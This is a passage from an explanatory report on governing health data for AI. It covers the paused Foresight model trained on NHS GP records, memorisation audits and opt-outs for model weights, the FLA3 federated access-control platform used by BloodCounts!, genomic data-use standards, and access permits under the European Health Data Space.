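| Foresight | The consortium's oversight board, including an NHS England representative | Latest approval on 22 December 2023 |
| Foresight | Independent advisers on data release | No review |

The table helps to explain why NHS England and the doctors gave different accounts. NHS England told Digital Health News that the GP profession's advisory group had reviewed the agreement (*AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, 2025). The British Medical Association (BMA), the doctors' trade union, said GPs did not know that their data were training an AI model. Both statements can be true, because the group, which includes BMA members, last advised on the agreement 28 months before Foresight began, when it had no reason to consider a model of this kind.

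medConfidential argues that HDR UK in effect approved its own projects. The Lords answers support only part of this, because no project could proceed unless NHS England's representative agreed. However, the preprint credits one of its own authors, who held a senior post at HDR UK, with coordinating approvals and access. An independent adviser would have been better placed to ask whether a general model belonged under a COVID-19 agreement.

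It was also unclear who the controller was. NHS England's register named many organisations as controllers, including about 16 universities, but not HDR UK, which had made the application. HDR UK told the ICO that it made no decisions about access. According to medConfidential, the ICO accepted this and found that NHS England was the controller. The ICO's report does not seem to be public, but medConfidential had argued the opposite, so it has little reason to invent the finding.

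medConfidential thinks the preprint contradicts what HDR UK told the ICO, because it directs anyone who wants the data to an HDR UK email address. An address for enquiries is weak evidence, since whoever reads the messages may simply pass them on. The author's role in coordinating approvals is better evidence, although coordinating a decision is not the same as making it.

### The pause

In May 2025, soon after the press release, the joint IT committee of the BMA and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) wrote to NHS England questioning whether the project was lawful, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*. By 4 June, NHS England had agreed to pause the project while its data protection officer carried out a review.

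The doctors' bodies did not object to AI itself. In an RCGP (2025) statement, its chair, Kamila Hawthorne, said AI could benefit patients and reduce GPs' workload, but patients had to be able to trust that nobody would use their data beyond what they had agreed to. GPs are also legally responsible for the records they hold, so they have a strong interest in knowing what happens to the copies. The committee asked NHS England to refer itself to the ICO.

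NHS England replied that the research had a data sharing agreement, that only approved researchers had worked on the data, and that its staff check every result before release, a check UK Biobank did not have. These safeguards help protect against a leak, but they do not answer the doctors' question about purpose.

The researchers argue that a model needs data from the whole population to learn about rare diseases and small ethnic groups. Each earlier COVID-19 model predicted one narrow outcome, such as death after admission, and could mislead when doctors applied it to other patients. The team kept the weights inside the secure environment and gave its industry partners, Amazon Web Services and Databricks, no access to the data or the model. It disclosed in its slides that the data were available only for COVID-19 research.

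medConfidential agrees that the project "could have been done safely". Its complaint of 6 July 2025 says that HDR UK stretched an emergency arrangement long after the emergency, and that more than 100 other projects had also gone ahead without independent review.

NHS England seems to have accepted part of this criticism. Minutes of its Advisory Group for Data, the current panel of independent advisers, show that in June 2025 NHS England ended the consortium's power to approve projects and sent the pending ones to the group. The group at first declined to support most of them. The applicants then rewrote their proposals, and the group advised NHS England to check that any later changes stayed within the legal directions that had authorised collecting data for COVID-19.

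Foresight never went through that process. NHS England's *AGD minutes 7th August 2025* (2025) mention that NHS England gave the group a verbal update, but not what was in it. According to medConfidential, the government issued a new direction in 2026 that allows wider reuse of the pandemic GP data. medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026) reports that the project was still on hold after the preprint came out, and that the team had not submitted it for approval. medConfidential understood in 2025 that the model was in a locked folder inside the secure environment.

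### A known origin and a disputed purpose

The origin of Foresight's data was always fairly clear. The register names the datasets, the applicants, the start date and the approval date. It does not show whether the permission for the GP data covered training a general model, and the entry's field for other approval committees is empty.

A model trained on several datasets may be used only for purposes permitted for all of them. Suppose researchers may use a hospital dataset to study any disease but a GP dataset only to study COVID-19. An analyst studying dementia can use the hospital data alone. But once a developer has trained a model on both datasets, nobody can separate the GP records' contribution from the weights, so the model may be used only to study COVID-19, even if the GP data made it more capable.

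Whether Foresight stayed within its permission depends on how one judges a model's purpose. If one judges it by the question the researchers asked, there is a good case that Foresight did. A person's risk from COVID-19 depends on their whole medical history, and the pandemic also delayed treatment for other illnesses, so a team could reasonably train on every kind of event to study COVID-19. The preprint describes tests only on direct and indirect COVID-19 outcomes.

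Another approach is to look at what the model can do and what its makers say it is for. The register entry's title includes "across the COVID-19 pandemic", but the entry also describes the goal as "a single model for all diseases in all individuals". NHS England's case study lists uses beyond COVID-19 as a later aim, which implies that the permission did not yet cover them. On this view, the team was building a general tool with data it could use only for a narrower purpose.

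The second approach seems better for models that others will reuse because, unlike a table of COVID-19 results, a model's weights can be used to answer thousands of questions besides the original one. If approval depends only on the first question, a developer could train a general model on almost any restricted data by choosing a suitable first test. A fair compromise would have been to approve the training but bar every other use until someone with authority over the GP data agreed.

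UK data protection law generally treats research as compatible with the purpose for which an organisation first collected the data, but the GP data came with a promise of narrower use. The 2026 direction may allow new work with the same data, though it would not by itself show that the earlier training was within the rules.

### What the weights may remember

A trained model can retain information about individual patients, even though it does not store their records as rows in a table. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (2026) studied this in models trained on heart traces, chest X-rays and health records from four large datasets. When a patient's old records were in the training data, the model's later predictions for that patient shifted towards their earlier state of health. This is probably because a person's records resemble each other over time, so a new record acts as a partial cue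 for the old one.

The finding matters for patients' treatment as well as their privacy. If a man was healthy in the training data and has since developed early heart failure, a model that partly recognises him may underestimate his risk. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* gives the example of Germany's breast screening programme, which uses an AI model trained on 1.2 million mammograms from the population it now screens.

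Foresight would be an extreme case, because the NHS would use it on nearly the same people who supplied its training data. Testing it on patients held out of training would miss the problem, because it could not have memorised their earlier records. The team would need to train a second version without some patients' records and compare the two versions' predictions for those patients. The study tested models that classify records, not models that generate them, so the size of the effect in Foresight is unknown.

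Privacy tests use a similar comparison. An auditor gives the model the first part of a patient's history and checks whether it can supply the rest. A correct answer does not prove memorisation, because a model can predict insulin after type 1 diabetes from general medical patterns. The auditor therefore also needs to test patients who were not in the training data, for comparison. The invented results below show how to interpret such a test.

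| Event the model had to predict | Correct for training patients | Correct for other patients |
|---|---|---|
| A common event | 41% | 40% |
| A rare diagnosis | 22% | 1% |

The model has probably learned the common event from general patterns, since it predicts it equally well for patients outside the training data. The gap in the second row suggests that it has memorised some patients' rare diagnoses. An auditor should also vary how much of a patient's history the model is given. The leak is serious if an attacker can extract another event by entering only three, but less serious if they need to enter 300, because they would already know most of the record.

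*Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) used records of 285,606 patients from MIMIC-IV, an American hospital dataset, and kept about a fifth of them out of training. The records are sequences of coded events, much like Foresight's. The median patient in the training set had 337 codes, and the longest record had 221,352. An average over all patients can therefore obscure a leak that affects only a few people with long or unusual histories, who may be the easiest to recognise.

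medConfidential says the Foresight team made no assessment of how it would show that the model contains no personal data. Since the team had a test set, NHS England could have someone run an audit of this kind inside the secure environment, even while other work on the model is on hold.

### Opting out after training

Patients in England have two main ways to opt out of data sharing. They can tell their GP practice not to share their record for purposes other than care, which kept some people out of the pandemic GP dataset. They can also register a national opt-out with the NHS, but NHS England did not apply it to the pandemic data. medConfidential accepts that this was legitimate for pandemic work but disputes that it was for Foresight. ZME Science reports that someone who had used only the GP opt-out would still have had hospital and vaccination records in the training data.

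Now suppose that a patient who was in the training data opts out in December 2026. The NHS can stop sending her GP record to researchers and can remove her from future datasets, because it can still link her code to her. None of this changes the weights. According to ZME Science, removing one person from a trained model is impossible, but that is too strong. A developer has several options, though each has a cost:

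- Retrain the model from the beginning without her record. This works but is expensive, and new opt-outs will arrive before the training ends.
- Split the patients into, say, 20 groups, train a smaller model on each and combine their predictions. An opt-out then requires retraining on about 2.85 million people instead of 57 million, but each smaller model learns from less data.
- Adjust the existing weights to reduce her influence, which is known as machine unlearning. This is much cheaper, but it is hard to prove that it worked.
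- Delete the model.

The most practical choice for a national model seems to be retraining on a fixed schedule, perhaps once a year, and leaving out the records of everyone who has opted out by then. Patients would have to be told that an opt-out takes effect at the next version. The developer would also need to know whose records were used to train each version, and the conflicting figures for Foresight's training data suggest that outsiders could not establish this now.

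### Is the model itself personal data?

If the model's weights are personal data, the controller has legal duties towards the people whose data they contain, and a hospital that receives a copy may take on similar duties. If the weights are anonymous, the patients lose most of their legal claims on the model.

The training data almost certainly counted as personal data. The records kept the dates of events, and medConfidential points out that the dates of three or more births are probably unique to one woman, so anyone who knows her children's birthdays could find every diagnosis in her record. Michael Chapman, NHS England's director of data access, acknowledged in ZME Science that nobody could be completely certain of preventing such re-identification. The ICO's finding that NHS England was the controller also supports this conclusion, since only personal data have a controller.

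This does not settle the status of the weights. Under the ICO's test for data, the question would be whether anyone could get information about an identifiable patient out of the model by means they are reasonably likely to use. The EDPB took a similar approach in a December 2024 opinion, which said that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if the chance of extracting those data is insignificant. The opinion does not bind British regulators, but it would be sensible for them to follow it.

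On this approach, whether Foresight's weights are personal data depends on an audit. As with coded records, the answer could differ between holders and change as attacks improve. A researcher inside the secure environment might be able to compare the model's output with the original records, but a hospital with only the weights could not. Until someone has run an audit, the cautious course is to treat the weights as personal data.

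Output checks also work poorly on models, because nobody can read several gigabytes of weights and see whose records influenced them. medConfidential therefore proposes that only findings leave the secure environment, such as evidence that a drug works better for a particular group of patients.

That would protect patients well but rule out the use the researchers most want, which is warning doctors about individual patients. NHS England could instead keep the model on its own servers, send doctors only the risk scores of their own patients, and log every request. It would then remain accountable for each use of the weights and could switch the model off if a use went beyond the permission.

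## Enforcing the access rules of five institutions in BloodCounts!

NHS England could pause Foresight because it controls the patient records and the computers that hold them. No institution has that much control in federated learning. Each hospital keeps its own data and sets its own rules on who may use it, and the software that connects the hospitals has to comply with all of those rules.

BloodCounts! is an international consortium whose members want to train AI models to detect disease early from the full blood count, a routine test that measures red cells, white cells and platelets. Prize money let the consortium hire a team and "really invest in the governance", one of its founders told Jhpiego, a global health organisation. Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues (2026) installed a platform called FLA3 at five institutions in the UK, the Netherlands, India and The Gambia, and describe it in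 *Building Privacy-and-Security-Focused Federated Learning Infrastructure for Global Multi-Centre Healthcare Research*. The three As stand for authentication (establishing who is asking), authorisation (deciding what they may do) and accounting (recording what happened).

### Why keeping data local is not enough

A hospital can break its own rules even if no patient record leaves the building. Suppose its ethics committee allows it to train an iron deficiency model with four named partners until 30 June. The hospital would be processing patients' data without permission if the coordinator sent it a training job on 1 July, a job for a leukaemia model, or a job on behalf of a company that never signed the agreement, and the hospital ran it.

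Approvals can be narrow even within one consortium. The Health Research Authority's *BloodCounts!* describes a study that uses blood counts to detect COVID-19 outbreaks and other public health events, and sets its duration at five years and one day. The consortium's work on iron deficiency used blood donors' data from a research collection with its own ethics approval. A platform that marked a hospital as "approved for BloodCounts!" would not have distinguished between these two approvals.

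Research on federated learning has mostly ignored this problem. *Recent Methodological Advances in Federated Learning for Healthcare* (Zhang, Kreuter and colleagues, 2023), by some of the same researchers, reviewed 89 papers that proposed new methods between January 2015 and February 2023. Only two of the methods checked that a contribution came from an approved member of the network before adding it to the model. Nearly all the papers described experiments in controlled conditions with no outsiders to keep out, so the missing checks do not show that real hospital networks were open to strangers.

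Flower, the widely used open-source framework that FLA3 extends, can check the identity of each hospital's server. NVIDIA's FLARE, also widely used, restricts what each site may do, but administrators fix those permissions when they set up the network. According to the FLA3 paper by Zhang and colleagues, neither checks during training whether a particular study's approval is still valid.

### Roles, attributes and a language for rules

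In role-based access control, permissions depend on a person's or institution's role. For example, a hospital might let every radiologist open chest scans. This is easy to run, but a radiologist's role does not include which study they are working on or when it ends. To limit access to radiologists on the pneumonia study until December with roles alone, staff would have to create a role for that study and remember to delete it in January.

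Attribute-based access control decides whether to allow a request using any relevant facts about the requester, the data, the action and the circumstances. These can include the requester's role, the study, the hospital and the date. The same rule then covers every study, and staff only have to keep the facts up to date.

XACML, the eXtensible Access Control Markup Language, is a standard for writing such rules so that software can evaluate them. It separates the program that makes a decision from the program that carries it out, so a consortium can change a rule without rewriting its training software. The decision program, or policy engine, gives one of four answers:

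- Permit
- Deny
- NotApplicable, if no rule covers the request
- Indeterminate, if the engine cannot evaluate the request, for example because a date is malformed.

FLA3 goes ahead with training only when the answer is Permit. If it also went ahead on the last two answers, an intruder could get in by sending a nonsensical date.

### Five requirements and the path of a request

The FLA3 team compared the data protection rules of the countries involved, along with HIPAA and the rules for approving medical research. They derived five requirements that a federated platform should enforce:

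- R1, authenticated institutional participation: the platform must know which hospital is asking, and connect it to facts such as its ethics approval and data sharing agreement.
- R2, study-scoped authorisation: approval for one study does not carry over to another.
- R3, role-based and least-privilege access: a hospital may do only what its role requires. A participant can train and evaluate the model, while an observer can only evaluate it.
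- R4, temporal validity: permission ends automatically when the approval, the study or the agreement does. The end date might come from an ethics committee, a contract or one of the EU's new data permits.
- R5, accounting and auditability: the platform must log every action that matters for security, so that an investigator can later establish who did what.

A request to train on a hospital's data goes through these steps:

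1. A program on the hospital's own server contacts the central server. The hospital has to make the connection because hospital networks usually block incoming ones.
2. Each side checks the other's digital certificate, which establishes that the request comes from a recognised institution but does not yet permit anything.
3. The central server sends the policy engine four facts: the hospital, the action (train or evaluate), the study and the time.
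4. The engine tests the request against its policies.
5. The engine writes the facts and its decision to a log and, if administrators have set up a signing key, signs the entry.

The test in step 4 combines four conditions:

Permit = (now < end of study) AND (hospital is a member of the study) AND (now < end of membership) AND (role allows the action)

The engine refuses if any condition is false or a fact is missing, so a hospital cannot avoid the date check by leaving out the date. Engineers call this failing closed. FLA3 runs the test when a hospital connects, when it joins a study, and in every round of training before the server averages the hospitals' updates.

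The signature lets an auditor detect any change to an entry, even without trusting the server, but it does not reveal whether a whole entry has been deleted. To guard against deletion, FLA3 relies on log files that software can add to but not rewrite. A cautious hospital would also keep its own copy of the logs.

R1 applies to institutions because ethics committees and sponsors approve institutions. If an employee borrowed a colleague's account, as reportedly happened at two hospitals in the UK Biobank case, the central log would show only the hospital, and the hospital would need its own records to find the person.

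### An ethics approval that expires in mid-study

The main example in the FLA3 paper is an ethics approval that expires during training. In this invented version, five hospitals train a model for 50 rounds, one a day, starting on 1 June. Hospital C's approval expires at the end of 30 June, and its ethics committee renews it on 10 July.

| Round and date | Without checks during training | With a check in every round |
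|---|---|---|
| 30, on 30 June | All five hospitals train | All five hospitals train |
| 31, on 1 July | Hospital C still takes part because its certificate is valid | The engine refuses C; the other four train |
| 40, on 10 July | C's approval is valid again, but it has taken part in nine rounds without one | Staff enter the new end date and C rejoins |
| 50, on 20 July | The final weights depend on the nine unapproved rounds | The log shows nine refusals and no unapproved round |

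Without the checks, the team could not simply subtract C's nine contributions. Each round starts from the average of the one before, so every later set of weights depends on those contributions. The team would have to go back to the weights from round 30, if it had saved them, and repeat the last 20 rounds. If nobody noticed until after publication, the results might be invalid.

The check works only if the date in the policy is correct and up to date. If someone typed 2027 instead of 2026, or the ethics committee withdrew its approval early and nobody told the consortium, the engine would let C continue.

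Some hospitals may have no ethics approval date to enter. When Amsterdam University Medical Centre took part in the iron deficiency work, its review committee decided that the Dutch law on medical research did not apply and waived formal approval. A rule requiring an approval number from every hospital would have excluded Amsterdam. For such hospitals, the consortium would have to use another date, such as the end of the data sharing agreement.

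### When all five custodians must agree

A shared model needs permission from every custodian whose data it uses. Suppose five hospitals have these invented policies:

| Custodian | Permitted research | Companies allowed? | Permission ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any health research | Yes | December 2027 |
| 2 | Blood disorders | Yes | March 2027 |
| 3 | Any health research | No | December 2028 |
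| 4 | Iron deficiency | Yes | June 2027 |
| 5 | Any health research | Yes | September 2027 |
| All five together | Iron deficiency | No | March 2027 |

The joint permission is stricter than any one of the five policies because each column takes its limit from a different custodian. Even a university studying anaemia caused by kidney disease would be refused access, although four of the five custodians might accept it.

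In XACML, the administrator chooses how to combine policies. When every custodian must consent, the deny-overrides method is suitable because one refusal blocks the request. The permit-overrides method would let a request through on one approval, so the most lenient hospital would in effect decide for the others.

The share of successful requests can fall quickly as custodians join. If each of five custodians would allow 80% of requests, and each decides independently, all five would allow about 33% of requests (0.8⁵).

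This is an illustration, because real custodians often refuse requests for the same reasons, such as a missing ethics approval. If all five refused the same 20% of requests, 80% would pass. If no two refused the same request, none would pass, because their refusals would add up to 100%. A consortium could estimate how much its members' refusals overlap by giving them all the same 50 sample requests and comparing the answers.

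If the engine refuses one hospital in a round of training, FLA3 continues with the others. If each hospital again has an independent 80% chance of taking part, at least four of the five would take part about 74% of the time, and at least three about 94% of the time.

This keeps studies running but can change the model. Blood counts differ between populations, so a model trained without the Gambian site might work less well for Gambian patients. A consortium should probably decide in advance which hospitals a study must include.

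### What the two trials tested

The March 2026 paper tested the rules and the model's accuracy separately. To test the rules, the researchers sent 47 requests to the policy engine. Of these, 28 covered ordinary cases, such as an observer trying to train, and 19 were attempts to get round the rules with missing, duplicated or malformed facts. The engine gave the expected answer every time. These results show that the engine applies the policies as the researchers intended, but not that the policies match the law, which the people who wrote them by hand might have misread.

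Installing the platform at five institutions showed that it could run behind different hospitals' firewalls and security rules. No model had yet been trained across the live sites, because approvals were still pending. The accuracy result came from a simulation in which a model predicted iron deficiency. The simulation used 54,446 blood samples from 35,315 people in INTERVAL, an English trial of how often people can safely give blood, and treated the trial's 25 donation centres as separate institutions.

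| Training data | Average AUROC across the centres |
|---|---|
| Each centre's own data | 0.845 |
| Federated across 25 centres | 0.872 |
| All data pooled | 0.872 |

The federated model beat the local one at 24 of the 25 centres, and the other centre already had the best local model. This is good evidence that federated learning can match pooling when the sites are fairly similar. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' claim that enforcing rules does not reduce accuracy, because the rules only determine who takes part and could have changed the accuracy only by excluding a centre.

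In a second paper, *Embedding-Based Federated Learning with Runtime Governance for Iron Deficiency Prediction*, Zhang, Deltadahl and colleagues (2026) used FLA3 to train a model with data at two real institutions, Amsterdam University Medical Centre and NHS Blood and Transplant, England's blood service. At each site, a model the team had trained earlier turned every blood count into 256 numbers. The two institutions then trained a small classifier on those numbers, so only the classifier's 41,601 weights travelled between them.

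Iron deficiency affected 2.8% of Amsterdam's training samples, which came from hospital patients, and 19.5% of the blood service's, which came from donors. FedAvg, the usual way to combine updates, gives more weight to the site with more samples. That was Amsterdam, although it had only about 1,200 iron-deficient samples and the blood service had about 6,000. Both sites got a worse model than they would have trained alone.

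| Method | AUROC in Amsterdam | AUROC at the blood service |
|---|---|---|
| Each site alone | 0.947 | 0.856 |
| FedAvg | 0.938 | 0.843 |
| FedMAP | 0.959 | 0.867 |

FedMAP, the team's own method, lets each site adapt the model and gives more weight to sites whose version fits their data well without differing much from the shared model. It improved the result at both sites, but the blood service's gain over its own local model was within the margin of error. The researchers did not run formal significance tests comparing the methods.

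The May study gives more direct evidence on governance. If a site tries to send weights outside its assigned time window, the policy engine blocks the request before any data are sent, and logs the rule and the time. The paper states that neither institution could have taken part without controls of this kind, which is plausible because they work under different national rules. However, it does not report how many requests the engine blocked, or why. It also does not test whether an attacker could learn about individual patients from the weights. FLA3 controls which institutions contribute, but it doesn't detect harmful updates from a permitted institution.

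The researchers have an interest in these results. The March paper discloses that two of its authors work for Flower Labs, which develops Flower. Members of the team also wrote the policy engine and FedMAP. The team has published the FLA3 code and its tests, so outsiders can check the work.

The network has also grown more slowly than planned. In *Announcing BloodCounts! and Flower Partnership*, Zhang, Roberts and colleagues (2025) expected 20 hospitals to join by the end of 2025 and a total of 108 in 2026, and said that a first study with hospitals in the UK, the Netherlands and The Gambia had proved the approach feasible. A year later, the team reported five installations. Live training was still awaiting approval, which people have to obtain even though software can check it within a fraction of a second. The team later reported live training at two sites.

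### Machine-readable permissions in genomics

FLA3's rules refer to a study by its identifier and do not describe its purpose. Genomics researchers have tried to express the permitted uses of data in a form that software can read. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health (GA4GH), which sets standards for sharing genetic data, approved two standards for this in 2019.

The Data Use Ontology is a list of standard terms for how data may be used, with 25 terms as of 2021. *The Data Use Ontology to streamline responsible access to human biomedical datasets* (Lawson, Cabili et al., 2021) divides them into permissions, such as "disease specific research", and modifiers, such as "not-for-profit use only". The terms form a hierarchy, so someone studying melanoma can find data that patients gave for melanoma research, for any health research or for research in general, but not data they gave only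 for diabetes research.

More than 200,000 datasets had these labels by February 2021, but 203,900 of them came from a single Japanese network that counted each sample as a dataset. The other custodians had labelled about 2,500 in total.

The labels make comparison easier, but someone has to choose the right one. Some data access committees have read a ban on "commercial use" in consent forms as excluding companies, while others have read it as excluding commercial purposes, whoever pursued them. A company could do basic research with the data only under the second reading. Patients who signed the form may have had either reading in mind, or neither. The ontology cannot resolve this ambiguity in old forms, so GA4GH also publishes model wording for new ones.

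The ontology is also deliberately small. Its predecessor, a set of 19 codes from 2016, did not let users vary or reverse the meaning of a code, according to *Getting your DUCs in a row*. The ontology added precision and more modifiers, but Lawson and colleagues chose not to represent every possible condition because a larger vocabulary would be harder to use and more prone to error.

Software can compare a request with these labels. *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management* (Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Broad Institute's matching program agreed with the human committee on all 51 requests in one comparison. With so few requests, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 6%. Agreement also doesn't show that the committee was right. The program advises the committee, which makes the decision.

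Committee members seem to value good record-keeping as much as speed. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data*, a global survey of committee members, 86% saw better record-keeping and auditability as a benefit of using software, and 63% saw shorter processing times as a benefit.

The other standard, the GA4GH Passport, carries the committee's decision to the computer that holds the data. Voisin, Linden and colleagues (2021), in *GA4GH Passport standard for digital identity and access permissions*, describe it as a digital identity that contains "visas". There are five types of visa:

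- a committee's approval to use a dataset
- the researcher's acceptance of its terms
- their status as a genuine researcher
- their employer and role
- a link between their accounts at different institutions.

A visa has an electronic signature, so any alteration in transit can be detected. It has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it sooner, for example when the researcher changes jobs. The computing system that holds the data checks the visas before it opens a dataset. According to *Implementation of Privacy and Security for a Genomic Information System*, later versions of the standard are meant to separate visas from other personal information and make the exchange more secure.

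A federated network could use both Passports, which identify people, and FLA3, which identifies institutions. The hospital's membership would determine whether a study may run there, and visas would determine which of its employees may start it.

### Rules that follow the data

XACML checks one request at a time and has no built-in way to work out which rules should apply to a new file made from an existing one. Dr.Aid, a research system that Zhao, Atkinson and colleagues developed mainly at the University of Edinburgh, addresses this gap (*Dr.Aid*, 2021).

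In one example, a provider shares a dataset and asks users to report every use of the date-of-birth column. A researcher makes two files from it, one without the dates of birth and one with only the year. Dr.Aid drops the reporting duty from the first file and keeps it on the second. Anyone who combines the two files takes on the duty, even if they have never heard of the original provider.

Dr.Aid uses provenance records, which scientific software produces as it runs, to work out which duties apply. Someone must first write down the duties attached to each dataset and how each processing step changes them. Because Dr.Aid lists the duties after the processing, it can remind a researcher of a duty but cannot stop a forbidden use.

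The team tested Dr.Aid on software that tracks cyclones and models earthquakes. They also translated 15 published data policies by hand and could express 90% of the rules that require users to do something or restrict what they do. The result was much worse for the Clinical Practice Research Datalink, a British database of GP records, where the standard method captured two of six such rules. Dr.Aid expresses duties well but had no general way to express prohibitions, which health data custodians need. The Datalink's terms, for example, ban using the data to identify or contact patients.

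| System | What software can read | Whom it identifies | When it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLA3 | Study, membership, role and end dates | The institution | Before and during training |
| Data Use Ontology | The uses that consent allows | Nobody | When a researcher searches or applies |
| Passports | Approvals and the researcher's status | The person | When the researcher opens the data |
| Dr.Aid | Duties, and how processing changes them | The user, if the provenance record names one | After processing |

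A system like Dr.Aid could be useful for trained models. FLA3 controls who trains and evaluates a model on its network, but not what happens after someone copies the finished weights to another computer. If the weights carried the joint permission of all five custodians, whoever received them would at least know that the permission covered only iron deficiency. The Dr.Aid team did not test the system on AI models.

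### What a policy engine cannot decide

Suppose a blood service and a life insurer both ask to train a model that predicts iron deficiency. The blood service wants to protect donors, and the insurer wants to set premiums. An engine can check that each has an approved study and a valid end date, but it cannot judge whether either purpose is in the public interest, which depends on who benefits, who might be harmed and what patients would expect. A custodian can write a rule against insurers, but only after people have made that judgement.

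Rahimzadeh and colleagues would have committees decide requests whose purpose does not fit the standard terms, requests from people without an institution, such as citizen scientists, and requests that might harm a community. Software could handle the ordinary requests, giving committees more time for the difficult ones.

Foresight would probably have passed all of FLA3's checks, because the dispute was about what its approval covered, not about who took part or when. FLA3 would have treated the project's identifier as valid until someone with authority changed the policy.

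## Access permits under the European Health Data Space

Hospitals chose to join N3C and BloodCounts!, and they can leave. Under Regulation (EU) 2025/327, which created the European Health Data Space (EHDS) in March 2025, a hospital will have to supply patient data for any project that a public authority has approved. Part of the regulation gives patients and doctors easier access to health records. Chapter IV covers secondary use, which means using health data for purposes other than the original one, such as research or training AI.

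In the earlier cases, the custodian usually held the data and decided who could use them. The Regulation separates these roles. The hospital becomes a "health data holder", and a new kind of authority, the health data access body, decides on access. The rules take effect in stages under Article 105.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 26 March 2027 | Deadline for countries to name their access bodies and for the Commission to adopt the main technical rules |
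| 26 March 2029 | Most rules on secondary use apply |
| 26 March 2031 | The rules extend to genetic and other molecular data, clinical trials, research cohorts, and data on social and behavioural influences on health |
| 26 March 2035 | Non-EU countries may join the cross-border network |

Developers should therefore be able to request a hospital's ordinary scans from 2029, but scans from clinical trials only from 2031.

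### Who supplies the data and who decides

Health data holders include hospitals, care homes, biobanks, disease registries, and companies that develop health products or wellness apps. Article 50 exempts individuals and very small firms, but a country can remove the exemption, so a small family doctor's practice might have to supply data in one country but not in another. Article 51 lists 17 categories of data that holders must make available, including patient records, insurance claims and genomes.

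Under Articles 55 and 57, each country names at least one access body, which can be a new public authority or part of an existing one. The access body decides on applications, collects the data from the holders, prepares them, and checks that users follow the rules. It publishes each application soon after receiving it, and publishes each permit or refusal, with reasons, within 30 working days. If these rules had applied in England, doctors there could have read an application for Foresight before anyone approved it.

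### Permitted and forbidden purposes

Article 53 lists the purposes for which an access body may grant access. Only public bodies, or organisations working for them, may use the data for public health, policymaking or official statistics. Companies can apply to use data for teaching, scientific research or improving care. Research includes "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms", such as those in AI systems and medical devices. The research must contribute to public health or to the assessment of health technology, or support the quality and safety of care, and must aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors.

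Whatever an applicant's other purposes, Article 54 forbids using the data to make decisions that harm the people concerned, set insurance premiums, decide on job offers or loans, advertise, or develop harmful products such as tobacco. Access bodies throughout the EU would therefore have to refuse the life insurer that wanted to predict iron deficiency.

Some cases will still need judgement. If a model predicts missed appointments, a hospital could use it to send reminders, which would help patients, or to offer fewer appointments to patients likely to miss them, which would harm those patients. The access body would have to judge the developer's purpose from the application. A general model such as Foresight would raise a similar difficulty. The permit must describe the purpose in detail, so a dispute about whether the model was used beyond that purpose would depend on the permit's wording.

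### One request to three countries

Suppose a company in Lyon applies in 2030 for a permit to use chest scans from hospitals in Porto, Graz and Turku to train a model that detects lung cancer.

1. The company searches the EU dataset catalogue, which connects the national ones (Articles 77 and 79). Each hospital has described its scans there and must check the description at least once a year.
2. It submits one application, through the French access body, through the body in one of the hospitals' countries, or through a Commission service (Article 67). It names everyone who would use the data and explains the intended use, the safeguards and the period needed. The system forwards the application to Portugal, Austria and Finland.
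3. The three access bodies decide separately, using the same criteria (Article 68). They tell each other what they decided, and one may recognise another's permit but does not have to. Any ethics review follows national law.
4. Each access body that approves asks its hospital for the scans. The hospital has three months to deliver them, and the body can fine it for each day of delay (Articles 60 and 63).
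5. The hospital or the access body de-identifies the scans, leaving out patients who opted out before the permit.
6. The company's engineers work in a secure research environment, which the Regulation calls a secure processing environment (Article 73). Each country may provide its own. The access bodies may also agree to use one run by the Commission.
7. The engineers ask to download the trained model. Reviewers check that it contains no personal data.

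The company saves the most work in steps 1 and 2, because it no longer has to find three institutions and fill in three sets of forms. After that, much depends on the countries involved.

| Stage | Common to all three countries | Decided in each country |
|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Catalogue and description format | How well each hospital describes its data |
| Applying | One application | Whether an ethics review is needed |
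| Deciding | Criteria, deadlines and forbidden uses | The decision itself |
| Preparing scans | Rule on when data must be anonymised | Who de-identifies them, and how |
| Training | Minimum security measures | Which environment to use |
| Releasing the model | No personal data may leave | Whether the weights meet that test |

The Regulation's deadlines show how long the company might wait.

| Stage | Ordinary limit | With extensions |
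|---|---|---|
| Access body decides | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospital delivers the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| Access body prepares the data | 2 months | 2 months, or longer if the body sets a later date |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

The time limit starts only when the application is complete, and a company that needs all three sets of scans must wait for the slowest country. N3C can be much faster because it already holds the pooled records when a researcher applies. Under the EHDS, an access body requests the data only after it issues the permit, so the hospital may have to prepare them from scratch. This keeps large collections from building up at the access body but makes each project take longer.

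Article 59 requires access bodies to publish, every two years, the average number of days between an application and access to the data. The first figures will probably appear in 2031. They will cover only the new procedure, so countries that want to know whether it is faster will need to measure their current waiting times before 2029.

### Logs, audits and fines

Article 73 would fix several of the weaknesses that the UK Biobank sale exposed. Access bodies must review the data in every download request, which UK Biobank did not do. Only people named in the permit may use the secure processing environment, each through an individual account, and its regular inspections must include some by outside auditors.

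The environment must also log who entered and what they did, and keep those logs for as long as auditors need them to check the processing. Access logs must be kept for at least one year, which is short compared with a permit that can last ten years. If an investigator in 2033 traced a leak to an export in 2031, an access body that had kept its access logs for only one year could not show who had been logged in. Even if the logs had been kept, they would not reveal that someone had shared a password.

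Article 64 of the EHDS Regulation allows fines of up to €20 million or, for a company, 4% of its worldwide turnover if that is higher. These fines apply to using data for forbidden purposes, taking personal data out of the secure processing environment and trying to re-identify patients. An access body can also revoke the permit and exclude the user from the EHDS for up to five years. It must tell the other access bodies, so a company sanctioned in Portugal could not hide this from Finland's access body. But each country decides whether its access body can fine public institutions, so a university hospital might face a fine in one country and none in another.

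Applicants from outside the EU qualify only if their country gives EU applicants comparable access or has joined the cross-border network (Article 91). This should spare access bodies some of the difficulty UK Biobank had in pursuing sellers abroad.

### Anonymised unless the developer needs more

Under Article 66, an access body must provide anonymised data if that is enough for the purpose. A developer who wants pseudonymised data must explain why anonymised data would not work. Under Article 69, someone who needs only statistics, such as the number of lung cancers by age group, can ask the access body to calculate them and does not see the records.

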